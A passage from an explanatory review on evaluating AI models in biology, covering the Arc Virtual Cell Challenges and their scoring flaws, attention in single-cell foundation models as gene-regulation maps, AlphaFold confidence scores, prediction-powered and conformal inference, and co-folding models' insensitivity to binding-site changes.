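The improvement is real but uneven. It is largest where the model had seen both genes, but Wang and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the additive formula, which would be the natural baseline there. For pairs of unseen genes, CellGemma is only slightly ahead of the average. scGPT is far behind it in every row, so the older model still does poorly under the new metric. Correlation also doesn't penalize errors of scale, so a prediction that is ten times too large gets the same score as one of the right size.

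The developers also ran a test that doesn't depend on any of these metrics. Some immune therapies for cancer target a protein called GPNMB and fail if the tumour has too little of it. Wang and colleagues used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that would raise GPNMB in thyroid cancer cells, then tested some of its suggestions in the laboratory. They found compounds that raised GPNMB and helped immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines. This is the most relevant kind of evidence for a laboratory, and it would be useful to know how many more working compounds the model finds than a cheaper selection method does.

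Still, the people who built CellGemma also picked the datasets, the metric and the competitors. Most papers that introduce a model have this weakness. A blind test removes it because an organizer collects new measurements, fixes the scoring in advance and hides the answers until everyone has submitted predictions.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, began such a test in 2025. It measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, roughly 1,000 for each of 300 knockdowns. Most public Perturb-seq data come from cancer cell lines such as K562. According to Arc Institute's *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, the institute chose stem cells because they are quite different from those lines. A model that had only memorized the usual data should therefore predict poorly.

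Teams received 150 of the knockdowns for training, according to *virtual cell challenge*, an account by the participant lcmchris. Another 50 were used to score models on a public leaderboard. The Arc Institute planned to release the final test set only a week before the deadline, which limited how much anyone could tune a model to it. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted entries and over 300 made a final submission.

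It scored them on three metrics:

- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error across all genes.
- The differential expression score (DES) measures whether a model names the right genes as going up or down.
- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) compares each prediction with the measured responses to all the knockdowns, and is high if the closest one is the right one.

Almost all models did worse than the baseline on MAE. This is the same pattern as in the first column of the earlier table, but on a larger scale, with about 18,000 genes, most of which hardly respond to any given knockdown. Arc Institute had expected the average to be very hard to beat on this metric, and had included MAE partly to catch predictions that no real experiment would produce.

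It failed at that because the rules gave a team no points for an MAE worse than the baseline but didn't deduct any either. LaPierre points out in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that a model already worse than the baseline could get much worse without losing points. Teams gave up on MAE and worked on the other two scores.

Participants soon discovered that they could raise their PDS by making all their predictions larger. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics recounts how one participant described such a trick in the contest's chat channel and others replied that they had found it too. A small example shows why it works. Suppose that knockdown A raises gene 1 by 4 units and lowers gene 2 by 4, while knockdown B raises both by 1. For A, a model that makes small predictions gives +1 for gene 1 and −1 for gene 2. PDS adds up the absolute differences, so this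 prediction is 3 + 3 = 6 away from A but 0 + 2 = 2 away from B. The model gets no credit because its prediction is closer to the wrong knockdown.

Multiplying the prediction by 20 gives +20 and −20, which is 16 + 16 = 32 away from A and 19 + 21 = 40 away from B. The prediction is now closer to A, the correct knockdown, although its average error per gene has risen from 3 to 16.

This happens in general. If p is the prediction for a gene, t its true change, and c a factor large enough to make cp larger than t in size, then

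|cp − t| = c|p| − t × sign(p).

When we add this up over all genes, the first term is the same for every knockdown in the comparison, so it can't affect which one is closest. Only the second term can, and it depends on the direction of the predicted changes, not their size. A high PDS therefore shows that a model gets the direction right for the genes that change most, but a biologist who reads the predicted changes as real amounts would be badly misled.

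According to the second-placed team, PDS also carried about twice as much weight as DES in practice. The third-placed team chose its scaling factors by testing them on the training data. Arc Institute didn't quite regard the scaling as a flaw, and noted that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on DES.

The winners, from the company BioMap, concluded that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on DES and MAE. They built the baseline into their model by giving it each gene's average expression and how often the gene responded to the training knockdowns. Another company, Turbine, led the leaderboard for a while with a regression method from 1970 and finished 15th.

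During the contest, Arc added another prize, for the best average rank across seven metrics among the 50 final entries that scored highest on the original three. Altos Labs won it, so scoring the same predictions in two ways gave two different winners.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2026

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task, with no training set this time. Teams received measurements of undisturbed cells from six cell lines and a list of genes to knock down, and had to predict the responses. Arc used three of the lines for the leaderboard and the other three to decide the result. It ranked teams on a combination of six metrics to make it harder to exploit a single score.

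Arc Institute called the task zero-shot because no team would see any response to a knockdown in these cells. It made the change because some cells, such as rare types or diseased cells that don't survive outside the body, are very difficult to experiment on. A useful model would apply to them what researchers have learned from cells that are easier to study.

In November 2026, Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced that its BioInsight AI Lab had won Arc's virtual cell competition. The fullest account of the results is a Chinese press report, DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Illumina scored 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263.

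Illumina's lead is large, but the order of the teams below it is nearly arbitrary. Only 0.0198 points separated second place from seventh. Predictions had to consist of individual cells, and Arc found that two ways of generating cells from the same average response could differ in score by 0.004 points, about twice the gap between third and fourth. Across 638 teams, leaderboard scores agreed fairly well with final scores, but FlowState rose from fifth on the leaderboard to second in the final ranking, and Xaira fell from second to third.

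### Looking up the answer in other cells

According to the headline of the Chinese report, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find the answers. These experiments were earlier knockdowns of the same genes in other kinds of cell, and using them was allowed because teams could train on any data. Nobody is reported to have measured the test cells themselves.

Read that way, the headline is largely accurate. According to DeepTech, the top five all took the same basic approach of starting from the measured response to a knockdown in other cells and adjusting it for the new ones. Illumina had its own atlas of knockdowns in more than 200 cell lines, and used statistical methods from medical meta-analysis to weight each earlier experiment. FlowState had no laboratory and no pretrained foundation model. It collected 222 public datasets from 128 studies and spent much of its effort making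 them comparable. The sixth-placed team also used public experiments, in 32 kinds of cell. The seventh hadn't fully disclosed its method, but a member wrote on social media that it had used public data.

Xaira was the only team in the top three to rely on a large foundation model, which it had trained on more than 37 million cells, many of them from knockdown experiments. Before submitting the model's predictions, the team combined them with earlier experimental results and corrected the combination statistically.

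Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 already appeared in public knockdown data for K562 cells, and 298 appeared in data for two other common cell lines. Almost none of the knockdowns were therefore zero-shot, and the contest measured how well a team could carry a known response over to a new cell line. It provides very little evidence about whether a model can predict the effect of a knockdown that nobody has ever tried. To test that, Arc would need to separately score the genes that are missing from all public data.

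When a team can look up the same knockdown in another cell line, a baseline that predicts no change, or the average response, is too easy to beat. A better baseline copies the response from the other cell line without adjustment. A score of 0.44 is hard to interpret without knowing how well copying would have done. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory board, gave a rough answer at the award event, where DeepTech reports he said that current models don't yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

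Arc's analysis of the ten best models on the leaderboard data supports this. It compared how different cell lines respond to the same knockdown. The similarity between their responses was 0.55 in the real experiments, but between 0.77 and 0.89 in the models' predictions. The models captured what the cell lines have in common and mostly missed the differences between them.

They also predicted far too many changes. In those cells a knockdown typically altered the expression of 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's winning model predicted a median of about 500, and Xaira's between 122 and 136. Even if all 44 real changes were among Illumina's 500, more than nine out of ten predictions would be false. A biologist following up on the list would waste most of the effort, but the predictions still won. It seems that a model can still score well on the six metrics if, like the imaginary model in the earlier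 table, it finds the right genes along with many wrong ones.

The models scored clearly worse on the cell line where knockdowns had the largest effects. In this line, U-87MG, which comes from a brain tumour, a typical knockdown altered 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two final cell lines. The teams had seen what undisturbed U-87MG cells look like, but only the hidden measurements showed how strongly they react to knockdowns. Someone who applies such a model to a rare cell type will have no such measurements, and so no direct way to find out whether those cells react more like U-87MG or more like the other two lines.

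## Attention in cell models read as a map of gene regulation

An attention head gives each pair of tokens a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much information it copies from one to the other. In Geneformer and scGPT the tokens are genes, so the weights form a gene-by-gene table.

Biologists would like a table of that kind for real cells. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and a gene regulatory network is a map of which genes control which. *Foundation models in omics research*, a 2026 survey, states the common view that attention weights "can be interpreted to infer regulatory networks". *scPRINT* describes how researchers get a network from scGPT. They average the attention weights over the heads of the last layer and over many cells, then compare the averages for cells with and without a perturbation.

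One reason to doubt this reading is that a larger attention weight can have a smaller effect. A head multiplies the weight by the content it copies and adds the result to the token. A weight of 0.9 on content of size 0.1 adds 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on content of size 5 adds 0.5.

Researchers first had this argument about language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out. The measures often disagreed, and a completely different set of attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020),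 Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. Most of this work used small classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas the version of Geneformer discussed below has 324 attention heads in 18 layers.

### Known links and new responses

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, distinguished whether a map of gene regulation recovers links that biologists already know from whether it predicts which genes will change when another is knocked down.

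Success at finding direct regulatory links doesn't guarantee success at predicting the effects of knocking down a gene, or the reverse. Suppose gene A turns on gene B, but a third gene turns B on instead whenever A fails. Knocking down A then hardly changes B, even though the link is real. Or A may control B only through a chain of other genes, in which case B responds strongly to the knockdown although there is no direct link.

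The study covered scGPT and Geneformer, four cell types, and experiments that turned genes down or up. It included 153 statistical tests, 95 of which produced a p-value. If there were no real effects, about five of those 95 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so Kendiukhov corrected for the number of tests, and 63 remained significant. The T cells and neurons contributed only seven usable perturbations each, so most of the evidence comes from K562 cells and from RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

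### Ranking the genes that respond

For each knockdown, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention weight with the knocked-down gene and checked whether the genes that changed were near the top. The score was AUROC, the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't. Suppose two of five genes changed, and they rank first and third. The changed gene ranks higher in five of the six pairs of a changed and an unchanged gene, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

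The comparison included a ranking by correlation, which measures how closely the expression of two genes rises and falls together in undisturbed cells. It also included rankings by a single gene's variance between cells, average expression, and dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which sequencing detects none of the gene's RNA.

| Ranking based on | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
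| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Average expression | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| All three gene properties | 0.90 | 0.94 |

In K562 cells, a typical knockdown changed about 56 of 1,999 genes. At an AUROC of 0.70, a changed gene ranks below about 580 unchanged genes on average, and at 0.88 it ranks below about 230.

Ranking genes by variance gives the same order whichever gene is knocked down, so the ranking contains no information about what that gene controls. It does well because some genes change easily and their changes are easy to detect. As with the average-response baseline in the previous section, if a model can't beat this ranking, its score is no evidence that it has learned anything more.

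Attention beat correlation in RPE1 cells, but it did worse in K562 cells when researchers turned genes up instead of down, scoring 0.55 against 0.65 for correlation. A study that tested only RPE1 cells might have reported that the model had learned regulation.

### Whether attention adds anything

A weak predictor can still be useful if it contains information that a strong one lacks. Kendiukhov therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict whether the gene changed in each of 559,720 knockdown-gene pairs. One version used only the three gene properties, and another also used attention. Kendiukhov tested both on knockdowns excluded from training.

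With the gene properties alone, the AUROC in K562 cells was 0.895. Adding attention lowered it by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. In RPE1 cells, adding attention raised the AUROC by 0.0001. More flexible statistical models and other scores made no real difference.

Another test compared each gene that changed with five unchanged genes of similar variance, expression and dropout rate. Attention alone scored 0.61, so it may hold a little information about particular pairs, but adding it to the gene properties again did not improve the score.

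### Planting a signal

A negative result is only as reliable as the test's ability to detect a real effect, which can be checked by planting a known signal and seeing whether the test finds it. Kendiukhov (2026) acknowledged in the preprint of *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* that it had no decisive check of this kind, but the published version includes one.

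Kendiukhov ran the same analysis on simulated cells with 300 genes, including 20 transcription factors that each controlled six to eight other genes. Adding information about pairs of genes now raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, so the analysis can find regulation when it is present. When Kendiukhov shuffled the list of true targets, the gain was close to zero.

The signal planted in the simulation was large, though. The simulation gave every gene the same variance, which removed the strongest competing predictor, and a gain of about 0.5 is nearly the maximum possible over a random ranking. In real cells, gene properties already score 0.895, which leaves much less room for improvement. The real dataset was big enough to detect a gain of 0.005, but Kendiukhov accepts that attention could encode a few direct links whose effect on the overall score is too small to detect.

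### Recovering links that biologists already know

Attention did better against TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets, with an AUROC of 0.75 in Geneformer's layer 15. Early layers more closely matched a database of proteins that physically interact. For each of nine transcription factors with at least four known targets in the data, attention in layer 13 ranked those targets above chance, with an average AUROC of 0.65.

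How much of this signal reflects regulation depends on the controls. Controlling for correlation between the two genes left 97% of the TRRUST signal, so attention doesn't merely reproduce correlation. Controlling for the expression properties of the individual genes cut the AUROC in K562 cells from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of the signal above chance.

Kendiukhov also proposed using the weights to score each link separately within groups of cells in similar states, then keeping the highest score. A link may be active in only one kind of cell, and averaging over all cells dilutes it. For example, a link with a strength of 0.6 in 200 cells and zero in 800 others has an average strength of 0.12. Kendiukhov reports that the method improved recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times, and that random groups produced no such benefit.

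The article attributes that figure to brain tissue, but the preprint's supplement gives the same ratio for simulated data. For Geneformer's real attention weights, the supplement reports a gain in AUROC of at most 0.06, and none in layer 13, which was already the best. The method as published also scores links within each group by correlation, not attention. Sorting cells by state is sensible, but it is uncertain how much it improves a map read from attention.

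Even a high AUROC can be of little use for finding links. In one set of scGPT tests on kidney cells, the AUROC against TRRUST reached 0.93. But only 51 of about 3.7 million possible links were known, so the known links ranked, on average, below about 240,000 other pairs. Lists of each gene's top candidates contained almost none of the known links.

Some of those other pairs may be real links that nobody has discovered, but a test against a database counts them as errors. The database covers only what biologists have chosen to study, and a model can match it without being able to predict anything new. A knockdown experiment can confirm a model's prediction of a previously unknown effect, but it measures a gene's total effect rather than the direct link. Discovering regulation requires both kinds of evidence.

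### Removing the regulatory heads

If certain heads encode gene regulation, disabling them should make the model's attention worse at predicting responses to knockdowns. Kendiukhov tested this by ranking Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each recovered TRRUST links, then disabling the best ones. Disabling the top five, ten or 20 left the AUROC at about 0.70, and disabling the top 50 lowered it only from 0.704 to 0.701, which wasn't statistically significant. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concluded that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones, and that the relevant computation is spread across the network.

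Part of this may simply reflect which layer was scored. The starting score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13. If Kendiukhov also read the weights from layer 13 after disabling each component, disabling anything later in the network could not have changed them, because each layer receives information only from earlier ones. That would explain why disabling every head in layer 14 gave exactly the original score, as did disabling the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 (within a layer, the MLP comes after attention), but disabling the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. The heads that best match TRRUST are mostly in late layers, so disabling random heads would have been more likely to lower the score. The random result is also fragile, since the preprint reports that disabling 50 random heads had almost no effect.

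The test on scGPT is more convincing. Kendiukhov disabled 20 of its 96 attention heads, let the change spread through the later layers, and measured how well attention recovered known regulatory links.

| Tissue | Drop in AUROC, top 20 heads | Average drop, 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 |

Here disabling heads did impair the model, but the supposedly regulatory heads were not consistently more important than the rest. Heads can also compensate for each other, so a small effect from disabling a few doesn't prove that the model never uses them.

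### Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

Attention weights describe one step of a computation and stay the same whichever output a researcher wants to explain. Attribution methods start from a particular output and work backwards through the whole network to estimate how much each input contributed to it. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues tested one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026).

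The first test was whether each method could identify the genes that mattered to models that classify cells. Genes were erased from the input, starting with either the most or the least important according to the method. If the method is right, the prediction should collapse much sooner when the most important genes are erased first. On scGPT, the gap between the two orders was about 5 for relevance propagation and 0.9 for attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. On two other cell models, attention rollout did about as well as a random order.

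To test regulation, they built an artificial network of 128 genes in which they knew every link, and trained a version of scGPT on it with an added component for predicting responses. They compared the attributions with 999 rewired networks in which each gene kept its number of links but was linked to different genes. Attributions to the knocked-down gene's own expression recovered direct links somewhat better than chance, but did not recover whether a link turned its target up or down. Attributions to the input that identifies the perturbed gene did better, about as well as ranking genes by how much the model predicted they would change, which doesn't require examining the model's internals.

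They then imagined a biologist who knows the truth about only the six genes that respond most to each perturbation. Judged on those genes, the attributions clearly beat random targets but not the rewired networks, which means they had picked out genes that respond strongly without identifying what controlled them. A biologist who compared the attributions only with random targets would have wrongly concluded that they revealed gene regulation.

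Attribution was more useful for checking the model itself. Predictions tended to be better when a larger share of relevance went to the perturbation input, with a rank correlation of 0.90, or 0.67 after controlling for simple properties of the output. Early in training, attributions to that input already matched the true links better than those from networks with random weights, when the model's predictions did not yet do so.

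Researchers haven't found a map of gene regulation in other parts of the network either. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched off sparse features, like those in the addition study, in Geneformer and scGPT. The effects matched the direction of real changes after gene knockdowns 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that many features in both models correspond to known biological pathways, but few respond specifically to the gene being perturbed.

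### What a new map would have to show

*Central Dogma Transformer II* reports a more favourable result for a different model, which also takes in DNA. The model's developers ranked 2,361 genes by their attention weight with the gene GFI1B, and separately by how much they changed in an experiment on GFI1B. The two top-100 lists shared 28 genes, compared with about four expected by chance.

This is much better than chance, but chance is a weak baseline. The obvious stronger one is the 100 genes with the highest variance. Several of the top-ranked genes control cell division, and such genes vary a lot in any growing population of cells, so the high-variance list might overlap with the experiment too. If attention still did better, the next step would be to test whether it improves a prediction that already uses variance and average expression. It would also help to check that the attention weights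 of an unrelated gene don't produce much the same top-ranked genes.

To show that the model uses the information in its attention weights, the developers would have to block attention between GFI1B and the 28 genes and check whether this changes the predicted responses of those genes more than blocking the same number of other connections does.

Attention weights need less validation when a laboratory uses them only to suggest experiments. *Geneformer-guided multiomics integration identifies Pbx1 as a network hub*, a study of ageing blood stem cells, acknowledges that attention weights don't establish regulation and uses them only to choose genes to test. This is reasonable if the chosen genes are better candidates than those from a simpler method, such as picking genes by variance. The laboratory could check by testing genes picked by each method, without telling the experimenters which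 method picked which gene.

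## Protein structure models used outside their training task

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues. The model learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that laboratories have measured. It also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, and low estimates turned out to be a good sign that part of a protein has no fixed shape. DeepMind had not trained the model to detect such parts, but biologists could check this use against existing measurements.

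### What the confidence score measures

The local distance difference test (LDDT) scores a predicted structure against a measured one. According to the review *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, it uses pairs of atoms that are within 15 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of each other in the measured structure. It calculates the share of these distances that the prediction matches to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four shares. For example, if a residue has four neighbours and the predicted distances to them are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å, the shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, so the score is about 56 out of 100.

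Nobody can calculate the lDDT score for a protein whose structure is unknown, so AlphaFold 2 predicts it for each residue. This prediction, called pLDDT, describes only local accuracy. Two halves of a protein can both have high scores even if the model has put them in the wrong positions relative to each other.

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared predicted and actual scores for 10,215 protein chains that were not in the training data. The line that best fitted the results was

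actual score = 0.967 × predicted score + 1.9,

so residues with a pLDDT of 90 had an actual score of about 89 on average. The score is therefore well calibrated, but the correlation was 0.73, which leaves almost half of the variation between residues unexplained.

### Low confidence as a sign of disorder

Many proteins have disordered regions, which keep changing shape. By one estimate, 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins are in these regions. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 on nearly all human proteins, only 58% of residues had a pLDDT above 70, the usual threshold for a confident prediction. They suspected that disorder explained many of the low scores, since a region without a fixed shape has no single right structure to predict.

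On a benchmark of 178,124 residues from CAID, a public assessment of programs that predict disorder, using low pLDDT to predict disorder gave an AUROC of 0.897, which was competitive with the best program built for the purpose. Another AlphaFold 2 output, trained to predict whether a residue would be visible in an experimental structure, reached 0.921.

This is close to the best validation an unplanned use can get, and it was possible because other researchers had already collected the measurements. Low confidence is still not the same as disorder, however. AlphaFold 2 sometimes fails on a region that has a fixed shape, and some regions fold only when they bind to another protein. *Real-time structure search and structure classification for AlphaFold protein models* reports that two disorder programs classified 14% to 18% of residues in a collection of proteins from many species as disordered,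 while 25% had a pLDDT of 50 or less and 36.5% had one of 70 or less. AlphaFold 2 also errs in the other direction, giving confident structures to nearly 15% of human disordered regions.

Wilson, Choy and Karttunen found in *AlphaFold2* (2022) that accuracy also depends on how a researcher turns the model's output into a prediction of disorder. A biologist can't measure how common disorder is simply by counting low scores, because the answer depends on the threshold.

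### Correcting predictions with a few measurements

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, showed how a small set of measurements can correct a large set of predictions. Suppose a model has made predictions f(X′) for N proteins that nobody has measured. A laboratory then measures n more proteins, drawn at random from the same population, so for these it has both the prediction f(X) and the truth Y. The corrected estimate of the average is

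average of f(X′) − average of (f(X) − Y).

The second term is the model's average error, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. For large samples, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

1.96 × √( variance of f(X′) / N + variance of (f(X) − Y) / n ).

Suppose the model classifies 30% of 10,000 proteins as disordered. Among 200 measured proteins, it classifies 32% as disordered, but the true figure is 26%. The model's estimate for the measured proteins is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 30 − 6 = 24%.

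The width of the interval depends on the variance of the model's errors. Of the 200 proteins, 8% are false positives, with an error of +1, and 2% are false negatives, with an error of −1, so the variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. If the laboratory ignores the model, the width depends instead on the variance of the true labels, which is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924, about twice as large.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
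|---|---|---|
| 10,000 predictions, uncorrected | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
| 200 measurements alone | 26% | ± 6.1 points |
| Predictions corrected with the measurements | 24% | ± 4.4 points |

The uncorrected predictions give the narrowest interval, but that interval does not account for the model's errors, and more predictions would only narrow it around the wrong value. Without the model, the laboratory would have to measure about 380 proteins instead of 200 to reach ± 4.4 points.

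A poor model widens the corrected interval but does not invalidate it. If the model had 15% false positives and 9% false negatives, its average error would still be 6 points, but the interval would be ±6.8 points. The laboratory would then do better to ignore the predictions.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to the question of whether the chemical tags that cells attach to proteins, such as phosphate groups, are more common in disordered regions. Bludau and colleagues had studied this question using AlphaFold predictions, which they treated as if they were measurements. They calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if tags and disorder tend to occur together.

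Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 data points with known answers from that study, hid most of the answers and tried to recover the odds ratio. Treating predictions as measurements gave an interval that was far too narrow and an odds ratio that was too high. The corrected intervals were valid, and narrower than those from measurements alone. The researchers needed 316 measurements with the predictions, and 799 without them, to show that the odds ratio was above 1. The reduction depends on the task, and was smaller for a question about gene expression in yeast, where predictions from a different model lowered the number of measurements needed from 900 to 764.

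Laboratories can need even fewer measurements if they choose which proteins to measure. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) reports that choosing proteins strategically answered the same AlphaFold question with 20% to 25% fewer measurements than choosing them uniformly at random, and over 75% fewer than the classical method.

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled which answers they hid, which a laboratory may not be able to do. In practice, the proteins with measured structures are often those that were easiest to purify and crystallize. If the model makes fewer mistakes on those proteins, the rectifier will be too small, and the formula does not detect this.

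### An interval for a single protein

Prediction-powered inference estimates a quantity for a whole population, such as the share of disordered proteins. Someone who wants to know how far off the prediction for one particular protein may be needs another method. Conformal prediction provides a range of answers for a single case, and works with any model. Suppose a model predicts the temperature at which a protein unfolds, and a biologist wants ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time. The most common version has four steps:

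1. Collect n proteins with measured unfolding temperatures that the model did not train on. This is the calibration set.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new protein, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 proteins, the biologist takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is 6°C and the model predicts 55°C for a new protein, the range is 49°C to 61°C.

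This works because, if the new protein is the same sort of case as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, for a target of 1 − α and errors without ties, the chance that the range contains the truth, called the coverage, is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) (*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, 2025). A bad model has the same coverage as a good one but wider ranges.

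The guarantee is an average over cases. If 80% of proteins dissolve in water and 20% sit in cell membranes, the ranges could contain the true value for 95% of the soluble proteins and only 70% of the membrane proteins, and the overall coverage would still be 90%. For a biologist who studies only membrane proteins, the ranges would miss the true value 30% of the time instead of the stated 10%.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Nine proteins are enough for a 90% range because 0.9 × (9 + 1) = 9, so the biologist uses the ninth-smallest error, which is the largest. But there is about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the resulting range will contain the truth for fewer than 80% of future proteins.

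### When the new cases are different

Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of results. Independent random draws from one population meet this condition. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that exchangeability is a strong assumption, because conditions often change over time or between places.

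Prediction ranges calibrated on one task are likely to be unreliable on an unseen task. Suppose a biologist calibrates a model's 90% ranges on natural proteins and then uses the model on artificial ones, for which its errors are typically twice as large. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ranges will contain the true value only about 59% of the time. The ranges look the same as before, so the biologist can't detect the problem without measuring some artificial proteins.

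If only the mix of inputs has changed, the biologist can weight the calibration cases to match the new mix, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) proposes. Suppose membrane proteins make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of the new cases. Each membrane protein then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each other protein 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and a given protein would have the same unfolding temperature in both settings. It can't help if the calibration set contains no membrane proteins, because there are none to weight.

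*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) handles gradually drifting data by giving more weight to the most relevant calibration cases, such as recent ones. Coverage may still fall below the target, but by much less than with the standard method.

In 2021, Gibbs and Candès introduced a method for when the change is large and nobody knows its form. As new answers arrive, it widens the ranges after misses and narrows them after hits. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the method's guarantee is weaker, because coverage is right only on average over the whole stream of cases. The method is also of little use for proteins if each answer takes months of laboratory work.

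The simplest solution is often to measure a few dozen cases from the new task and recalibrate. All these methods need either measurements from the new task or an assumption about how it differs from the old one.

### Binding sites where a drug should no longer fit

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, or ligand, binds to a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. Their developers trained them for this task, so only the drug or binding site is absent from the training data.

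On PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. When given the location of the binding site, it placed over 93% correctly, compared with about 60% for a conventional docking program, which searches for the position that fits best according to approximate physical rules.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether co-folding models respond to physical changes. Like the probe for a known law of gravity, their test relied on scientists knowing what should happen. They made three versions of CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, by replacing the 11 residues that touch the ATP. The first version used only glycine, the smallest amino acid, which empties the site. The second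 used only phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills it. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

They gave the altered proteins to the models AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound in each case.

| Binding site | Chance that ATP is bound, in simulation | Where the models put ATP |
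|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | In the site |
| Emptied | 42% | In the site |
| Filled | 0% | In the site (two models), or shifted but still close to it (the other two) |
| Properties changed | 0% | In the site |

The emptied site is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the simulations suggest that ATP could still bind there much of the time. The other two versions are much stronger evidence against the models. Several of these predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

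Masters and colleagues obtained similar results for three of the four models with MEK1, an enzyme that was not in the training data. They then altered 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on the original and altered versions. When its confidence was above 80, it placed the ligand within 2 Å of the original position in 78% of the unaltered complexes and 42% to 52% of the altered ones.

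Masters and colleagues also changed the ligand. Glucose binds to one enzyme through its five alcohol groups, which they blocked one at a time by adding methyl groups. In their simulations, the chance that glucose was bound fell from 91% to 81% with one methyl group and to 6% with two. Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond and left even the fully altered sugar close to the original site. Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulations the sugar usually stayed bound with one methyl group, so moving the ligand isn't necessarily a sign that a model has the physics right.

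One likely cause of these failures is the input. Co-folding models take in a protein's sequence and a set of related sequences. Masters and colleagues argue that after a few residues change, a search will probably return the same related sequences, so most of the input stays the same.

The test is somewhat unfair because the models can't output that a ligand doesn't bind, so they always have to put it somewhere. Real drug projects also rarely involve changing 11 residues at once. But a single mutation can make a tumour or a virus resistant to a drug, and if a model fails to account for 11 changes, there is little reason to be confident that it would account for one.

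### Familiar and unfamiliar complexes

A benchmark usually tests a model on structures published after its training data ends. These structures can still resemble the training data, because laboratories often publish the same protein many times with slightly different ligands. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts test cases by their similarity to the training data. Its benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes published after September 2021.

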